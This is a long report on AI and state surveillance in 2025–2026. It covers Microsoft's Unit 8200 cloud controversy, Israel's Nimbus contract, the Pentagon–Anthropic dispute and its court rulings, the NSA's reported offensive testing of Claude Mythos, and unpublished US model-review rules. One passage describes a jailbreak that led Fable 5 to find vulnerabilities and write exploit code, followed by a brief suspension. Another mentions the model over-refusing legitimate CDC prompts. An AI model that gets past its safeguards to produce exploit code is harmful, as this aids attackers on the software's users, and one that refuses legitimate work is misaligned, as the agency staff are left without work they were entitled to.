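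In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that an investigation team had visited the subsidiary over concerns that its managers had not been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Azure, including by units other than 8200. Several governance managers left too, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge. According to ArcaMax, neither Haimovich nor Microsoft said he left because of the investigation.

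That same month, EFF, Amnesty International and three other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. In June, Microsoft instead published a five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reported that the factual findings had not changed and that nobody had looked at the ministry's content at any stage. The company promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. The summary did not mention the departures in Israel.

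Outsiders therefore still have no official account of what was in the store. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that the processing facilitated war crimes. The regulator could demand records that Microsoft has chosen not to publish, though probably not recordings that have left Microsoft's servers.

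The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism rather than internal criticism or whistle-blowing. This understates the insiders' role, since the journalists relied on leaked company files and on sources within both Microsoft and the unit. Without those insiders, the secret might have lasted much longer than the roughly three years it did.

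### The Nimbus contract

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Israel had already tried to guard against such risks in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021.

+972 Magazine (2025) described two of the contract's terms in October, citing Israeli Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian had obtained, including a final version of the contract. One forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. The other applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and bans it from telling Israel. The company must then pay the Israeli government an amount made up of that country's dialling code followed by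 zeros. The Wire gives the examples of 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). The contract calls these payments "special compensation", but the arrangement became known as the "winking mechanism".

Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. Their denial leaves open whether they agreed to the clause, because a company could sign it and never receive a secret order for Israeli data. A company that did receive one would have to break either the contract or the court's ban.

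The first term may matter more for surveillance. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its ordinary terms of service applied, but the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to do the same, as +972 Magazine pointed out. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. Globes reported estimates that defence units had since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. If the recordings are now on Amazon's servers under the Nimbus terms, Amazon has no contractual right to cut off access, even if it knows what they are.

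## Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans

Israel's Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how the Israeli government uses their products. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, similarly demanded that its contracts with AI companies allow "all lawful purposes", with no further limits. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepted most of this but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human involvement. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Two courts have ruled on the label under different laws, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

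### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The most detailed public record of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It describes a usage policy that let military customers analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

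That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that their emails became public on 30 June through one of the company's lawsuits.

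Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

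The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) reports that the government had previously reserved this label for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei.

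On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### What the exception would have changed

Anthropic's exception mattered only for legal mass surveillance, because an "all lawful purposes" clause already excludes illegal surveillance. A good deal of mass surveillance may be legal. For instance, agencies can read public posts and buy personal data without a warrant, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement does. Much of the relevant law dates from a time when an agency still needed staff to go through the records it had bought on millions of people. Anthropic wrote in its emails that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in domestic surveillance and that legislators had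 not written the current laws with AI in mind.

Suppose a military analyst wanted Claude to combine purchased phone location data with social media posts to profile everyone in a city who had attended a protest. An "all lawful purposes" contract would allow this if no law forbade it, but Anthropic's terms would not.

The exception would have protected only Americans, and only from surveillance that used Claude. The Pentagon could still have bought the data and run another company's model on it. Lin's order doesn't say how many people an agency would have to watch before the surveillance counted as "mass", so the two sides could easily have disagreed about a particular project.

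Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the exception, which Lin described as "a purely contractual limit". Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see those either. The limit would have depended on military staff obeying it or on somebody reporting a breach. It might still have had some effect, since a government lawyer or analyst who objected to a project could have pointed to the contract.

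Lin's order contains no evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or planned to. The Pentagon's refusal to rule this out in writing is weak evidence of such plans, because officials objected to any limit beyond those set by law.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing use for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and existing safety and oversight rules. OpenAI nevertheless said its models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

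Critics pointed out that the clause left room for lawful mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an addition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet formally signed it. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms after the addition |
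|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased personal data | No separate term reported | OpenAI says the ban covers it |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | May analyse foreign intelligence | Need a new agreement |
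| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI says the contract, the law and cloud-only access rule them out |
| Company's control once the model is in use | None | Runs and updates its own safety filters; cleared staff stay involved |

On paper, OpenAI's addition is stricter than Anthropic's exception because it names purchased data and isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. But the clause, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for such surveillance, which may not cover information about Americans that an analyst picks up while investigating someone else. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court could read it as banning only what the law already bans.

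TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original text had left open "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance". Brown thought the new text dealt with this, but added that the world should not have to rely on trusting AI laboratories or intelligence agencies. The Intercept (2026) was more sceptical, saying that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised further questions about how far it would go for the government.

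Much less is known about Google and xAI. Like OpenAI, they agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems, according to Urwin. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They showed that Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses including intelligence and "warfighting". Many pages were heavily redacted, and the only contract for classified networks was OpenAI's, so Google's and xAI's terms for classified systems were still missing.

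### The government's argument

Americans elect the president who commands their armed forces and the Congress that writes surveillance law. If the law allows too much surveillance, voters can elect legislators who will change it, but they can't vote out Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. Anthropic partly agreed, since Amodei's statement accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

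The principle also applies to companies with other politics. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits might be alarmed if another supplier refused to let the army use its software to defend a particular ally. An army that buys from hundreds of companies could hardly operate if each imposed its own rules on top of the law.

The government was also concerned about depending on a supplier. The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander may not have time to make that call during an attack.

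Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

Outsiders can't fully rule that out by inspecting a model. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). A model can also fail a government user even when no one intends it to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

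### The replies

The argument about elected officials is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. But the argument doesn't justify ordering every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that order.

The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for warfare, because the government sometimes decides in secret what surveillance the law allows. Under PRISM, voters could not object to the government's legal interpretations because those were secret. Congress hasn't settled the rules for purchased data either, since the House passed a bill in 2024 but the Senate never did. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a law, and the supplier can drop its limits whenever it likes, but for a time the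 contract may be the only limit.

The government's argument about sabotage weakened in Lin's court. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed Claude model can't change on its own and that Anthropic can't access it. An update requires a completely new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Amodei had also told officials before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to how the military had used Claude in the operation Michael cited.

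OpenAI's deal makes the technical argument harder to accept. OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and can update them, so it has more control over a model in use than Anthropic did. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI accepted its terms and therefore has less reason to interfere. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on how much the Pentagon trusts each company and has little to do with the technology. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

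### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The older law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin blocked that designation and Trump's order on 26 March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026)).

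On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The official justification looked to her like a pretext. Michael had written it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although Michael was also negotiating the contract and Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

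The Pentagon insisted that the label still applied despite Lin's ruling. Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This position was legally defensible because Lin's ruling didn't cover the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation.

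The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

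On 25 September the court ruled 2 to 1 for the government. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority held that no bad motive was required because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Hegseth responded on X: "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

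Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberately deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply-chain attacks. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any developer that rejected an important term. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative record points to different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

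Both rulings can stand, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. But the rulings conflict over the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to sign, although both considered the same memo by Michael.

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.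 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who can check

The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude in the meantime. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if Anthropic won completely in court, that would not put its surveillance exception back into the Pentagon's contracts.

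OpenAI's limits are now more important, and it says it can enforce them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". Her argument is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. A model that runs only in a data centre is hard to build into a drone, but an analyst can use it through the cloud to examine Americans' records. A safety filter might be unable to determine from the text of a request whether the people named in it are Americans or where their data came from. Even if OpenAI's security-cleared staff noticed a violation, secrecy rules could stop them from telling the public.

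Outsiders know even less. Newspapers reported the dispute within weeks, but the contracts signed in July 2025 became public only after about fourteen months and a lawsuit, and records of how the military uses the models remain classified. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that layers of opacity would severely hinder the public's understanding of the effects of military AI. OpenAI says the Pentagon "shares our commitment" to avoiding domestic surveillance, but outsiders can't verify this.

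The dispute shows that not all technology companies quietly do what the state wants. Anthropic refused in public, even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue if the measures stayed in force. But its refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI for long, because OpenAI signed an agreement within hours. Other companies have also seen that a company can be punished for refusing. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies said the punishment discouraged professionals from debating the risks and benefits of frontier AI.

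The dispute is also some evidence that the government does not have a much stronger secret model. Until 2026, Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon allowed on its classified systems, according to Urwin, and Hegseth was willing to consider emergency powers to keep it. He would have had little reason to do so if the military already had a far better model, unless only a small group knew about it or had access to it.

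## Claude Mythos and its use by the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic in the spring of 2026, the NSA, which is part of the same department, was using a Claude model that wasn't available to the public. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and explained why it was too dangerous to release, but hadn't announced that the NSA was using it.

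### From internal use to a public version

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes Mythos Preview as far more capable than anything the company had trained before. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it carried out a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff began using the first early version on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum and 42 days before Anthropic announced the model.

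The secret may not have lasted that long. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) says leaked company material had hinted at the model two weeks before the announcement. Some outside companies had also been using it for several weeks by then.

Anthropic's main worry was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write code to exploit many of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic gave model access to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

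Mythos gave the NSA a real advantage over anyone limited to public models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and found that it solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no earlier model could complete. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Some people thought the alarm was exaggerated. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, cites a Reuters report in which a researcher with early access said that AI for finding vulnerabilities had existed for "months if not years". In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the NSA's advantage may have been short.

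| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use of Mythos Preview began | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic widened access | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released a new model as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Selected partners (Mythos 5) and the public (Fable 5) |
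| 12 June | The government restricted both versions | No customers |
| 26 June | The government partly cleared Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The public, with Mythos 5 still restricted |

The public got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. When a user asks for such work, an older model answers instead. So the public still couldn't use the abilities that most interested the NSA, and Anthropic said so openly. In October it created three levels of access to its strongest models, which security professionals can apply for.

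### How the NSA's access became known

On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing government use of Mythos Preview. Axios also cited two sources that month who said the NSA was already using the model. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too.

Anthropic had named 11 partners and described the rest only as "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software. One of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed organizations. Few readers would have guessed that from Anthropic's description, although the NSA protects secret government systems. Anthropic had given a hint, though, by disclosing that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined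 to comment on Axios's report, and the NSA didn't respond. British intelligence agencies, by contrast, acknowledged that they had access through the AI Security Institute.

In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Paganini's summary, two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the software. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, and only later explored offensive uses.

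Later reporting supports this account. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the NSA was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One former senior official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". Since two newspapers reported much the same thing, the NSA probably did explore offensive uses, but neither report shows that it used Mythos in a real attack.

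Anthropic's published terms did not cover such work. The system card says partners received Mythos Preview "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only", so if the reports are right, the NSA had different terms or an exception. Either would have been consistent with Anthropic's wider policy, which already allowed military customers to conduct offensive cyber operations. But someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression of what at least one user was doing.

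### The reported ban on using Americans' data

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* article from 23 May, is the original report of the NSA's contract. US officials told the *Times* that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified agreement to let the agency keep using the company's products. The agreement would not include "any lawful use", the wording the Pentagon had demanded, and would bar using the model on Americans' data.

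If that description is accurate, the NSA accepted a stricter limit than the one Anthropic had requested from the Pentagon. The earlier limit covered only mass surveillance, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for requesting it. Officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with the stricter limit because the law already restricts how they gather information on Americans. The White House wanted the contract to be a model for agreements with other companies.

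The NSA also had a practical reason to compromise. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed advanced Nvidia chips that were in short supply on the agencies' classified networks, while Mythos could also run on older chips. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to continue using Anthropic's model to get around the shortage, despite the Pentagon's supply-chain label. An agency that lacks the chips to run the newest commercial models is unlikely to be running a much larger secret model on the same networks.

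Outsiders can't check the contract's limit on Americans' data. Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified, and the officials who described the contract had an interest in making it sound acceptable. Sanger and colleagues reported in August that the NSA was still allowed to use Anthropic's products, but this doesn't show that the final contract included the limit. Biddle needed a lawsuit to get the military's July 2025 AI contracts, and a classified contract would be even harder to get.

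Even the full text might not make clear what the NSA may do. "Americans' data" could mean only data that the agency deliberately collects about Americans, or it could also include their messages to foreigners the agency targets under Section 702. Under the broader definition, the NSA would have to remove Americans' messages before using Mythos on its intercepts. Congress's intelligence committees or the NSA's inspector general could investigate how the agency handles these messages. Anthropic's engineers inside the agency might notice a violation, but they probably couldn't report it publicly, like OpenAI's cleared staff.

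### Senator Warner and the classified systems

The best-known claim about the NSA's use of Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June, he argued that the government should have to test the most advanced models before release. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner quoted General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, as saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The quotation spread on social media without context, and some people took it to mean that an AI had attacked the NSA.

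The work was an authorised security test, in which the government used the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official didn't say Mythos had exploited them that quickly. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites *The Economist*'s defence editor as saying that a US official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

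Warner was repeating a conversation to support a policy he wanted, while the officials had reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks. The government has published no test results that could resolve the difference between their accounts. In both accounts, though, the model quickly found weaknesses in classified systems. Warner's remarks also show that at least one member of Congress with oversight responsibility knew about the NSA's use of Mythos, but they do not show how much the agency had told him.

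### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The department used its power over exports of sensitive technology, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

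The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if its tests were accurate, the argument is strong, because withdrawing Fable 5 would not have kept those abilities from anyone.

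The government could reply that it didn't know on 12 June how serious the jailbreak was. If the same technique had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, waiting several weeks for a complete analysis could have allowed serious harm. This is a reasonable argument for a short suspension, but a weaker one for giving the company no written explanation.

Anthropic worked with the government on an additional filter, which the company said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after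 a 19-day absence, with tighter restrictions than before.

Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order, although they may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. According to the official cited by *The Economist*'s editor, the agency's security testers lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Anthropic's partner programme. This is hard to reconcile with a coordinated plan to give the state better AI than its citizens. It also suggests that the NSA had no equally good model of its own for this work, or at least none that those testers could use.

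The government nevertheless showed that it could take a commercial model away from the public within hours, without new legislation or a prior court ruling. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models and gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the department acted before that testing could have begun. The model's removal also raised suspicions that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration's allies denied. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

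The public learned of this intervention because Fable 5 already had users and Anthropic explained why it had disappeared. If the order had come before 9 June, the public might not have known about it unless Anthropic or an official disclosed it. Future interventions may well come before a model is released. In the settlement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The government can therefore expect to use some of Anthropic's strongest models before the public does.

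### How much Anthropic and the NSA concealed

Anthropic's behaviour is evidence that companies don't always hide their most powerful AI. It announced Mythos Preview within six weeks of first using it internally, described its dangers in detail, and published a system card even though it wasn't releasing the model generally. However, a company about to seek investors benefits from publicising an exceptionally powerful model, and Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the *Financial Times* report on the NSA. An intelligence agency that had built a similar model wouldn't have that incentive to announce it.

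Better evidence supports a narrower suspicion, that the government can get access to a powerful model without telling the public who is using it, why or on what terms. When Anthropic widened access in June, it declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic also redacted parts of its public risk report on Mythos Preview, although it showed the redacted text to technical staff and promised to show it to some outside reviewers. The public learned about the NSA's access, offensive tests and contract from unnamed sources.

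The NSA probably kept its access to Mythos secret for about two months at most, because the model wasn't widely available even to Anthropic's staff until 24 February. In the reporting on Mythos, neither Anthropic nor the NSA denied that the agency had it. They declined to comment or didn't respond, which kept the details secret without anyone having to lie.

The NSA reportedly used Mythos to find flaws in American systems and to test whether the model could break into foreign ones. None of the reports says that the agency used it to monitor a population. Hacking could help with such monitoring, since an agency that broke into a foreign phone company could copy its customers' records.

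## The unpublished US rules for reviewing new AI models

The NSA got Claude Mythos through a private arrangement with one company. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites all developers of very capable models to submit them for government testing before release. Officials then wrote a seven-page framework for these reviews and showed it to some of the largest AI companies, but refused to publish it.

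### What the order covers

The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is public in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the reviews. They first had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of how well a model can hack. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

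The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly to protect important infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

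The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, but Trump called off its signing in May hours beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people involved had wanted the reviews to be mandatory. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had argued against the 90-day period. He called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

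Section 3 is about hacking ability. It doesn't mention surveillance, either as a danger to test for or as a prohibited use of the models agencies receive. A model could be excellent at sorting intercepted messages and still fall below the threshold. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on how the government uses a model during the review, and these might rule out everything except testing. But those requirements were supposed to be in the framework, which is unpublished.

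### The testing body that stopped publishing

The government already had a body for testing AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI's parent agency access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

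In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so they were broader than the benchmark in Trump's order. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

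CAISI did publish some of its findings. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes this as a pause while the government implemented the order. At the time, there was concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, was one of the officials responsible for the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

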